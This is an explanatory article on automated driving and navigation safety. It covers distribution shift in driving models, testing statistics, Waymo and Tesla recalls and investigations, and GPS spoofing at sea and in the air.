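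Clearer displays would have been most useful on the *Royal Majesty*, where two small letters showed that the ship had lost its satellite position. An alarm or an automatic comparison with the other navigation system would have been even better. On *Manawanui*, a prominent warning that the autopilot was overriding the crew's commands might have saved the ship. A display doesn't help someone who is looking at a phone. At Shady Grove, the remedy was a change in the rules.

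Advertising can undermine some of this work. Funk reports that Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct an orchestra. In a survey of owners of three manufacturers' partial automation systems, cited by the NTSB, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more unrelated things at the wheel. The survey cannot show whether the comfort or the behaviour came first, but the range suggests that design and marketing affect what owners think their systems can do.

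### What European and American tests require

The European Union has required new car models to have a camera-based or similar distraction warning since 2024, and extended this to all new cars in July 2026. The system must monitor the driver's gaze during both manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP's tougher criteria are voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignores them cannot get the best rating. Euro NCAP also tests adaptive cruise control at up to 130 km/h, slightly faster than either Ford was going, to see how it responds to a stationary vehicle.

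The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. IIHS began rating partial automation safeguards in 2024. Its tests include whether the system detects a driver holding a phone-shaped object and whether it registers a weight attached to the steering wheel as a hand. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require monitoring that counts repeated glances and distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road.

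Federal rules on emergency braking are further along. From September 2029, a standard will require most new light vehicles to avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to come on, with no required minimum reduction in speed.

Even so, the effect could be large. The NTSB calculates that a car that can just stop in time from 62 mph must start braking 146 feet (45 metres) from the obstacle. A car doing 74 mph that brakes equally hard from the same distance hits the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, slowing from 74 to 39 mph before a rear-end collision would cut the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Under this standard, a Ford obeying the 45 mph limit in Philadelphia would have had to stop in time without its driver's help.

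### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Emergency braking has a good record. Homendy cites a 2017 IIHS study that found 50 per cent fewer rear-end crashes among cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Partial automation usually comes in the same car, so its supporters can easily credit it with benefits that come from emergency braking.

In 2024 IIHS tried to separate the effect of partial automation from that of crash avoidance features by comparing cars that had both with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, it found that the cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate. IIHS concluded that partial automation was a convenience feature, and the NTSB agrees.

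The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so the result is weak evidence about newer hands-free systems. The comparison also included all cars that had the feature, whether or not their drivers were using it. If drivers switched it on for 10 per cent of their distance and it halved the crash rate while on, the car's total crash rate would fall by only 5 per cent, which a study could easily miss. If it doubled the crash rate while on, the total would rise by 10 per cent, which might also be hard to detect. The finding is good evidence against large benefits, but it does not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

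More recent figures are mostly distances. Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reports that Ford's customers reached one billion miles in autumn 2026. Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its partial automation by the end of 2025. The national rate of roughly 12 deaths per billion miles is not a fair comparison, because it includes city streets, country roads and old cars, whereas hands-free BlueCruise runs only on motorways and in recent models. Ford's reports are also likely to be incomplete, given how it learned of the 2024 crashes. A fair test would compare similar cars on the same roads, with the automation on and off, and would need distance data that manufacturers do not have to publish.

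Carmakers are giving drivers more to supervise. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* describes a second generation of BlueCruise that will handle motorway interchanges at launch. Within a few years, Ford wants it to drive from door to door, past traffic lights and pedestrians, with the driver still watching. Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Rivian plan similar systems for 2027. City streets may keep drivers more alert than an empty motorway does, but a driver who looks away in a city has less time to recover. At 50 km/h, a car covers nearly 70 metres in the five seconds that the 2022 Fords allowed before the first alert.

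## How performance falls when conditions differ from training

Ford's plan to take BlueCruise from motorways to city streets would also change what the software has to handle. An error rate measured on motorways does not predict how many mistakes an attentive driver would have to catch among traffic lights and pedestrians.

Distribution shift has a formal definition. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct output for it, such as the position of every vehicle in view. The training data follow a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and correct output. A shift means that the distribution in use is different:

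P_training(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

After training, the inputs can change, or the correct response to a given input can change. Snow on a runway changes the inputs. If engineers trained a landing aid on summer images, the white runway looks different from those images, although it is still in the same place.

The inputs can also change without anything new appearing, because familiar situations become more or less common. If s is a type of situation, then

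P(x, y) = Σ P(s) × P(x, y | s),

and only P(s) changes. A harbour camera trained on ordinary weekdays will see far more dinghies during a regatta.

The correct response to the same image can differ between regions. For example, a ship entering a European harbour keeps red buoys on its left, while one entering an American harbour keeps them on its right. A sharper camera won't help unless the software also knows which region it is in.

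Operators cause many shifts in conditions themselves, by fitting a new camera, putting the software in another vehicle, changing the map or opening a service in another city. One decision can change several things at once. If an operator moves software from a car to a bus, the cameras sit higher, which changes the images, and the heavier vehicle may need to brake earlier for the same obstacle. Unlike fog, these changes are scheduled, so the operator can test for them in advance.

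### The same errors in a different mix

Suppose a model makes errors in 0.1 per cent of ordinary scenes and 5 per cent of work zones. In a city where work zones make up 1 per cent of scenes, its total error rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%.

In a city where they make up 10 per cent, it is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%.

The error rate is four times as high in the second city, although the model is unchanged and no single scene is harder. Work zones cause about a third of the errors in the first city and 85 per cent in the second. Halving the error rate in ordinary scenes would barely lower the second city's total, to 0.545 per cent. To match the first city's total of 0.149 per cent, engineers would have to cut the error rate in work zones from 5 per cent to 0.59 per cent.

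An operator can't foresee this from the average error rate alone. It needs a separate error rate for each type of situation and a count of how often each type occurs in the new city.

### From Germany to the United States

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, measured how well a car detector trained on one continent works on another. They trained it on lidar data from KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather, and tested it on data that Waymo had recorded in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. They scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real cars and reports fewer false ones. A detection counted only if the predicted three-dimensional box closely matched the true one. On the easiest cars, those in full view within 30 metres, the detector trained on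 KITTI scored 11.9, while one trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3.

The detector from Karlsruhe found many of the American cars but got their size wrong. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck more than five metres long, while Germany's was a four-metre hatchback. When the researchers gave each detected car its true dimensions and changed nothing else, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. A very low score can therefore come from one consistent, correctable error. The error still matters on the road, because a car that underestimates a truck's length by a metre may pull in too early after overtaking it.

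### New cities

Many recent experiments use nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. For *CityGen* (2026), Qian, Yang and colleagues trained some models on both cities and others on Singapore alone, then tested them all in Boston.

| Result in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, average precision | 16.5 | 10.2 |
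| Overlap of predicted and true street layout | 76.0% | 43.5% |
| Average distance between planned and human path | 0.87 m | 1.05 m |
| Planned paths that collide | 0.37% | 0.44% |

The change of city does not explain the whole difference. The models trained only on Singapore had fewer than half as many examples as those trained on both cities, whose training data may have included the Boston test streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about 85 per cent of the standard nuScenes test data overlaps geographically with the training data.

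They found the same problem in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark with scenes from four cities, where 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. To measure the effect, they divided the cities into separate areas for training and testing. They compared models trained on the old and new divisions, using 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. NAVSIM scores driving from 0 to 100 on measures including collisions, leaving the road and progress. The three models with cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower if they had not trained in the area. A model given only the car's own motion scored 1.5 points lower, probably because the two training sets also differed in other ways.

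Most of the loss came from scenes that scored zero. For one model, DiffusionDrive, their share rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent. Its average loss was 6.9 points at places where a training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the old division of the data predicted roads that no camera could see, which suggests that they had memorised the streets. On nuScenes, separating the training and test areas raised the collision rate of another model, SparseDrive, from 0.08 to 0.79 per cent.

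Memorising streets helps a self-driving taxi that never leaves them, at least until roadworks change the layout. But it also makes the taxi's test score a poor predictor of how well it will drive in another city.

In one experiment for *Driving on Memory* (2026), Löwens, Funke and Condurache removed the test locations from the training data, and the overall score on a related benchmark rose slightly instead of falling. That benchmark partly uses artificial views from positions away from the recorded route. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded scenes, leaving Pittsburgh out of the training data. Two models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. It is still unclear whether memorising streets also raises scores on artificial views.

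A driving system can also fail in a new city even when it has accurate information about its surroundings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in a simulator that gave them the positions of roads and vehicles directly. A planner trained to imitate Boston drivers reached its goal in 42 per cent of Singapore scenarios. Much of that poor result comes from the method and the small amount of data, because a planner trained the same way in Singapore reached its goal in only 55 per cent. A planner trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, also kept left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on.

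Switching to the other side of the road does not always make a planner drive worse. *TerraZero* (2026) describes planners that learned by practising in simulation, without human examples. One trained only on American maps, with right-hand traffic, was tested in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It scored 0.747 on a measure of how closely its driving resembled people's, and a planner whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The American-trained planner had apparently learned to follow the lanes wherever they led, while the imitator in the other experiment had learned to keep to one side. The effect of a shift therefore depends on what a model has learned as well as on how different the two places look.

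### New cameras and vehicles

The largest drops occur when the cameras change. In a comparison by Zhu, Qu and colleagues in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a camera-based detector trained on nuScenes has an average precision of 4.0 on Waymo's data, compared with 55.2 for a detector trained on Waymo's data. In *CoIn3D* (2026), Kuang, Ding and colleagues attribute the near-total failure to differences in camera configuration. For example, Waymo's cameras are 0.75 metres higher than those used for nuScenes. But the cities differ too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the cameras.

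Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, recorded identical simulated traffic with two sets of cameras, one placed as on an SUV and the other as on a small car. The small car's cameras were 50 centimetres lower and somewhat closer together. When six detectors were trained on images from one set and tested on images from the other, their average precision fell by a mean of 19.6 points.

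The loss varied widely between designs. When the researchers moved detectors from the SUV to the small car, StreamPETR scored 17.3, compared with 52.7 for a version trained on the small car. BEVFormer, which collects information from the images into a fixed grid around the vehicle, scored 50.8, compared with 61.1 for a version trained on the small car. A manufacturer that wants to use one detector in several models of car could therefore avoid much of the loss by choosing a suitable design.

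Developers may also be able to predict how much performance will fall with a different camera arrangement before collecting any images. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) proposes a measure of the difference between two camera arrangements that needs only their calibration data, such as position and angle. In simulated scenes, this measure correlated strongly with the drop in performance.

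### Weather and other modes of transport

Researchers often study bad weather by altering recorded images. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* that dense fog, changes in brightness and random image noise can sharply increase the errors of driving models. Altered images let researchers compare the same scene with and without fog. But the traffic in them still behaves as it did in clear weather, so they leave out the slower cars and longer gaps of real bad weather.

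All these measurements come from cars. A railway, airline or shipping company can't use them to estimate how much accuracy its own detector would lose, because detectors on trains, aircraft and ships need to recognise different objects, often from much further away. Even a test in the right mode of transport may cover few conditions. The 49 driverless train runs in the Netherlands took place on one line between June and September, so they provide no evidence about snow, and little about lines with different surroundings. An operator needs results for detecting obstacles on a railway, runways or other ships from its own lines, airports or waters, in every season it plans to run.

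### How much testing a new setting needs

If a system fails in a share p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95 per cent confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 work zones without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 work zones without a failure, and below one in a million takes three million. With one failure in n work zones, the rate could be as high as about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 4,700 work zones to show that it is below one in 1,000.

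The encounters must be independent. An operator learns little more from a bus passing the same roadworks 300 times than from a few passes, and 300 images of one pedestrian are closer to one encounter than to 300. Poh and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error from whole drives instead of single scenes. If a bus route has one work zone every 500 kilometres, 3,000 encounters take 1.5 million kilometres. A fleet of 100 buses that each drive 200 kilometres a day could cover that distance in 75 days, but it would keep passing the same few sites.

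An autopilot that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one of the same kind. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight openly available autopilots and found this inconsistency in most of them. A car might merge safely into a small gap and then fail with a larger one. Engineers therefore have to test the easier cases too, even though testing only the hardest ones would save time.

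Tests in one setting are only partial evidence of how software will perform in another. Suppose an operator tests its software in 100,000 encounters in a city where 1 per cent of them involve work zones, which gives 1,000 work-zone encounters. In a city where 10 per cent of encounters involve work zones, a test of 10,000 encounters would include as many. The first test therefore provides only as much evidence about work zones as a test a tenth of its size in the second city.

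The old record is worth nothing for situations that it doesn't contain. Suppose a shuttle has handled 30,000 encounters in a warm city without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.01 per cent. In its next city, 5 per cent of encounters happen in snow. If nothing is known about the snow, the shuttle might fail every time, and the bound for the new city is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5%.

| Snow encounters without a failure | Upper bound in snow | Upper bound for the new city |
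|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.06% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.015% |

Testing in snow lowers the bound far more than further driving in the warm city could. (Each of the two bounds holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent.)

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the shuttle does as well on dry streets in the new city as it did on dry streets in the old one. The NAVSIM results suggest that it may do worse if it has memorised its old routes. The National Academies committee warns more generally that statistical guarantees for learned models rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

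Findings about how a model behaves may not carry over either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) studied driving models on one side of the road and recorded seven predictions about the other side before calculating the results. Three of the seven predictions failed.

### How much of the gap the remedies close

A remedy can double a model's score and still leave it far below the score of a model trained in the new setting. The table therefore shows what share of the original drop in performance remains after each remedy. Each row uses its own test, so these shares are only a rough guide to which remedy is better.

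| Remedy | Change of setting | Score without remedy | Score with remedy | Score if trained there | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for average car size | Germany to US | 11.9 | 53.3 | 85.3 | 44% |
| Add ten labelled local scenes | Germany to US | 11.9 | 70.9 | 85.3 | 20% |
| Retrain for varied cameras | nuScenes to Waymo | 4.0 | 38.1 | 55.2 | 33% |
| Redraw training images from the new camera positions | SUV to small car, simulated | 31.8 | 42.5 | 50.3 | 42% |
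| Add synthetic Boston images, object detection | Singapore to Boston | 10.2 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 54% |
| Add synthetic Boston images, street layout | Singapore to Boston | 43.5 | 50.8 | 76.0 | 77% |

More varied training data help most when they resemble the new setting. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, a detector trained on nuScenes, which covers two countries and includes rain and darkness, scored 36.7 on Waymo's easy cases. One trained on data from the ride-hailing company Lyft scored 64.7, although Lyft had recorded only around Palo Alto, in clear daytime weather. Lyft's data came from the same part of California as some of Waymo's, and its lidar was more detailed than that of nuScenes. Using ten labelled local scenes produced better results still. For an operator moving to a new city, a small local dataset is probably more useful to start with than a large one from elsewhere.

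Simulation works well for changes that engineers can describe exactly, such as the position of a camera. It works less well for the look of a whole city, as the synthetic Boston images show. Its best result was in driving decisions. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues let their Boston planner practise on a map of Singapore against copies of itself, and its success rate rose from 42 per cent to between 87 and 94 per cent. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. However, the planner never had to recognise anything in an image, and the researchers do not consider it ready for real roads.

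**Adaptation** changes a finished model, or the data it receives, to suit the new setting. On a real car with five cameras, Zhu and colleagues raised a detector's average precision from 4.1 to 42.0 without retraining it. They redrew the images as the original cameras would have captured them, corrected the model's built-in assumptions about camera height, and made it update its memory at the same rate as in training.

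The same project shows how adaptation can go wrong. The team tuned a planner on local driving and then rewarded it for plans that scored well as a whole. Its test score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but when it drove in simulation, its success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 per cent and collisions rose from 4.4 to 12.2 per cent. The planner tended to start each plan slightly too fast. This barely affected the score, but a car carries out only the start of each plan before making a new one, so the extra speed built up. When the team rewarded the planner for the result of repeated short steps, and for changing speed as human drivers do, success rose to 95.2 per cent. The test had only 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed on them.

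A model can also adapt while driving. In the method of Fang and colleagues, the software adjusts about 0.1 per cent of its parameters to make its perception more confident and to make its earlier predictions of the car's position match where the car went. It rejects any adjustment that makes the match worse. Under fog, noise and similar changes, this recovered an average of 36.4 per cent of the lost path accuracy and removed 30 per cent of the added collisions, but it recovered only 9.3 per cent of the loss in NAVSIM's overall score. Most of the damage remained. A vehicle that changes its own software on the road is also no longer running exactly the version its makers tested.

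**Large pretrained models** start from much more varied data, which should leave fewer situations unfamiliar. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues cite work by the British company Wayve in which such models drove in new cities without local training if the cities were similar enough to those in the training data. The models still needed local examples for cities with distinctly different traffic. The National Academies committee says this breadth also makes it harder for engineers to tell what conditions the training covered. An operator may therefore know less about which cities a model can handle, even if it can handle more of them.

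## Unfamiliar conditions in service: closed lanes, school buses, fog and false positions

In an experiment, researchers can confirm a distribution shift by testing the same detector with and without the change. For vehicles in service, the public evidence is mostly recall reports. In these, a company describes a fault to the regulator in a few sentences and rarely mentions its training data. A car that drives into roadworks may have failed to recognise the cones, or it may have recognised them and responded wrongly. Training on more images of cones would help only with the first problem. No public filing establishes that unfamiliar data caused the faults in the Waymo cases below, although it could explain some of them.

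### Waymo's move onto freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis began carrying passengers on freeways (motorways) in November 2025, after years on city streets. Freeways have no traffic lights and few pedestrians, but crews may close a ramp or a lane overnight, and a car can reach the closure at 100 km/h. The service eventually covered parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

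In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs they did not recognise and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' recognition of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into the construction zone. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over avoiding the construction zone, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

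The Phoenix entries are better candidates for distribution shift than the Bay Area entries, because the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. At least some of the Bay Area entries may have been planning errors. The report doesn't state whether the training data lacked signs like those in Phoenix, or whether the cars saw them too late or too briefly. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so an up-to-date list of roadworks could have kept the cars away even if their cameras had missed every sign.

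Waymo again restricted freeway driving in May, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority than other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered a construction zone anyway. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle able to drive without a person had the update.

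The fix did not hold. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to the recall documents described by Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. (The dates of the best-known entries, by three cars on Route 101 near Burlingame, are uncertain. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) puts them on 5 November, while Rivers places them a day before the incident described next.)

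That incident involved a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass the officers and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. A spokesman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May entries. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, to "evaluate our performance", a spokesperson told Paoletto (2026) for *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

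The filings list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The update may still have reduced the rate of entries per closure. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first period, and it has not published how many closures its cars passed in either period. If they passed four times as many in the autumn, the rate fell by nearly 80 per cent. But the department could conclude without knowing the rate that the cars were still entering these zones, where people work on foot.

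On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall over its cars entering closed freeway lanes, without a finished remedy. It attributed the entries to "unusual circumstances", which leaves unclear whether the June update failed or the cars met a different problem. For now, Waymo does not allow its cars to drive on freeways, which prevents further entries without a better detector.

News reports give different numbers of vehicles because they describe different recalls.

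| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Moving off while a school bus is still stopped | 3,067 | Update complete on 17 November 2025 |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update complete on 29 June 2026 |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Unfinished when filed, with no freeway driving meanwhile |
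| Another recall filed the same day | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Update complete on 6 November 2026 |

The June figure covers cars that had Waymo's fifth-generation system and could use freeways without a driver. The November figure covers cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

### Hand signals and floods

The hand-signal recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The fault was that a car could stop correctly but then fail to stay stopped.

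A human driver who loses sight of the officer behind a passing lorry normally assumes that the instruction still applies. Waymo's software may have lacked a reliable way to retain the instruction, though the company has not explained the fault in that much detail. If so, the software had interpreted the gesture correctly but lacked a rule for how long it remained valid. Waymo finished updating the cars about two weeks before it filed the recall, so there has been little time to find out whether the repair works.

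A recall over flooded roads, filed in May 2026, involved a similar failure to respond adequately to a detected hazard. On faster roads, a Waymo could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). As with the freeways, Waymo restricted the conditions its cars could drive in while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA records that it tightened its weather limits and updated the cars' maps.

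### School buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop and wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to the children. NHTSA opened an investigation into the fleet based on this one reported incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been others.

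Waymo's explanation of the school bus failures, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is much more detailed than its account of the freeway entries. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved the car out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

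This was a planning error that Waymo's own update exposed. The buses had not changed, and Waymo describes cars that had already stopped or were stopping for them. There was a narrower shift inside the software, because the planner began to receive predictions unlike those it had handled before. The old feature and the new prediction method could each pass its own tests, so engineers would have had to test them together, with a stopped school bus, to find the fault.

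Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix so that its cars no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the school bus. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo refused because it considered its recent fixes sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

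They were not enough. By early December, the district had reported at least three more incidents that happened after the update was complete, according to The Washington Times (2025). The NTSB is investigating other incidents from January 2026, including one in which a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026.

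Most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if it greatly reduced how often they occurred. Suppose the cars illegally passed four buses a week in the nine weeks between the release and the completed fix, and one a week in the 50 weeks since. There would be 36 incidents before the fix and 50 after, although the weekly rate had fallen by three-quarters. The fleet's mileage and school holidays would also affect the comparison. We can conclude from NHTSA's statement that the cars kept passing stopped buses, but not that the update had no effect.

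Waymo's reply is weak evidence too. A car gets a citation only if somebody sees or films it and the authorities then act. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation; the company found it through its own monitoring. Eight months without a citation might mean that later updates have largely solved the problem, but confirming that would require a count of every encounter with a stopped bus, which Waymo has the data to make.

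The causes of the later incidents are still unknown. The old conflict between clearing the way and waiting may remain in some situations. The cars may also have failed to recognise the bus's signals, a separate fault that the original fix was not designed to repair. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes does not show that its cars are safe around school buses, because they can break this rule many times before a child is in the way.

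### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

Poor visibility is a simpler case in one respect, because investigators know it affected the camera images. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a partial automation system that relies on cameras. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which FSD was in use and glare, fog or similar conditions reduced visibility.

NHTSA's investigation began with four crashes. The regulator has since linked nine incidents to the problem, including one fatal crash, and was examining six more when Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* appeared. The investigation now focuses on Tesla's degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert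 until immediately before the crash, according to the regulator's findings quoted in Briefly's *teslas full self driving is on the cusp of a recall*.

A simple model of fog explains why a late alert is of little use. Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background with distance d, roughly as

C = C₀ × e^(−3d/V),

where C₀ is the contrast close up and V is the visibility, the distance at which only 5 per cent of the contrast remains. If the visibility is 100 metres, a dark car 50 metres ahead keeps about 22 per cent of its contrast. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 146 metres to stop. An alert that comes when the other car appears at 100 metres is therefore already too late. The system has to warn the driver about the fog before there is anything to see in it, or slow down. At about 70 km/h, the driver could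 just stop within the 100 metres.

It is less clear how much of this is a training problem. Training on more images of fog might teach a model to use faint contrast better. But training can't restore the part of a picture that low sun has turned completely white, because those pixels contain no information about the road. A second type of sensor might help. Tesla used to fit radar as well as cameras, and the investigation also covers the change to cameras alone.

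Tesla began updating this software in 2024, and the update might have prevented some of the crashes under review. But NHTSA did not know which cars had received it, so nobody outside Tesla can yet determine whether the fix has worked. The regulator also suspects that Tesla has under-reported crashes of this kind, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall or the closure of a case. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In its most recent published step, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla on 2 July for more data, due by 12 August. The request also covers a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*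 (2026). That change could make drivers more likely to miss the alert, even if the detection behind it worked perfectly.

### False positions at sea and in the air

Interference with satellite navigation can make a position reading wrong while it still looks normal, whereas fog makes a camera's picture visibly worse. The receivers in the cases below use no machine learning, but automated ships and aircraft depend on the same satellite positions.

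A GPS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. For satellite i, the apparent distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c × b,

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of one microsecond in a signal's arrival changes the apparent distance by 300 metres.

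Jamming drowns out these weak signals with noise, and the receiver usually loses its position. Spoofing replaces the real signals with imitations timed to match some other place. The false position then fits the equations as well as a true one would, so the receiver can report it as accurate.

As a distribution shift, spoofing mainly changes the correct response to an input. The coordinates a ship receives are ordinary but no longer give its true position, so software that checks only for unusual inputs may not detect the problem.

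A spoofed position can lead an autopilot off course gradually. If a spoofer makes a ship's apparent position drift east by half a metre per second, the autopilot steers west to compensate, and after half an hour the ship is 900 metres west of its track while the chart display shows it on course. Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this kind of attack in 2013 on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The crew could feel the yacht turn while the display showed it going straight.

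In June 2017, a ship near Novorossiysk in the Black Sea reported that its GPS had intermittently lost the signal and then showed a position about 25 nautical miles (46 kilometres) from its true position, with an indicated accuracy of 100 metres. The ship's master also saw about 20 other vessels on the AIS display, all apparently at the same airport. The US Maritime Administration issued an alert that described the incident as unconfirmed, and no accident followed.

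No navigator would believe that a ship was at an airport, so this error was easy to catch. A position that was wrong by one kilometre might go unnoticed, as the gradual error on the *Royal Majesty* did. AIS makes the problem worse because each ship broadcasts the position from its own receiver. A ship outside the affected area, with a working receiver, can still get false positions for the traffic around it. Collision avoidance software that relies on AIS might turn to avoid a ship that isn't there, or fail to avoid a real one. Radar would usually reveal the error if a person or program compared it with AIS.

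Interference with satellite navigation has become routine for aircraft in some regions. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported that losses of the GPS signal increased by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Six countries around the Baltic told ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025. In April it affected more than a quarter of flights there. These figures count disruption of all kinds, and most of the flights continued safely. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operations staff, estimated that spoofing alone affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by that August.

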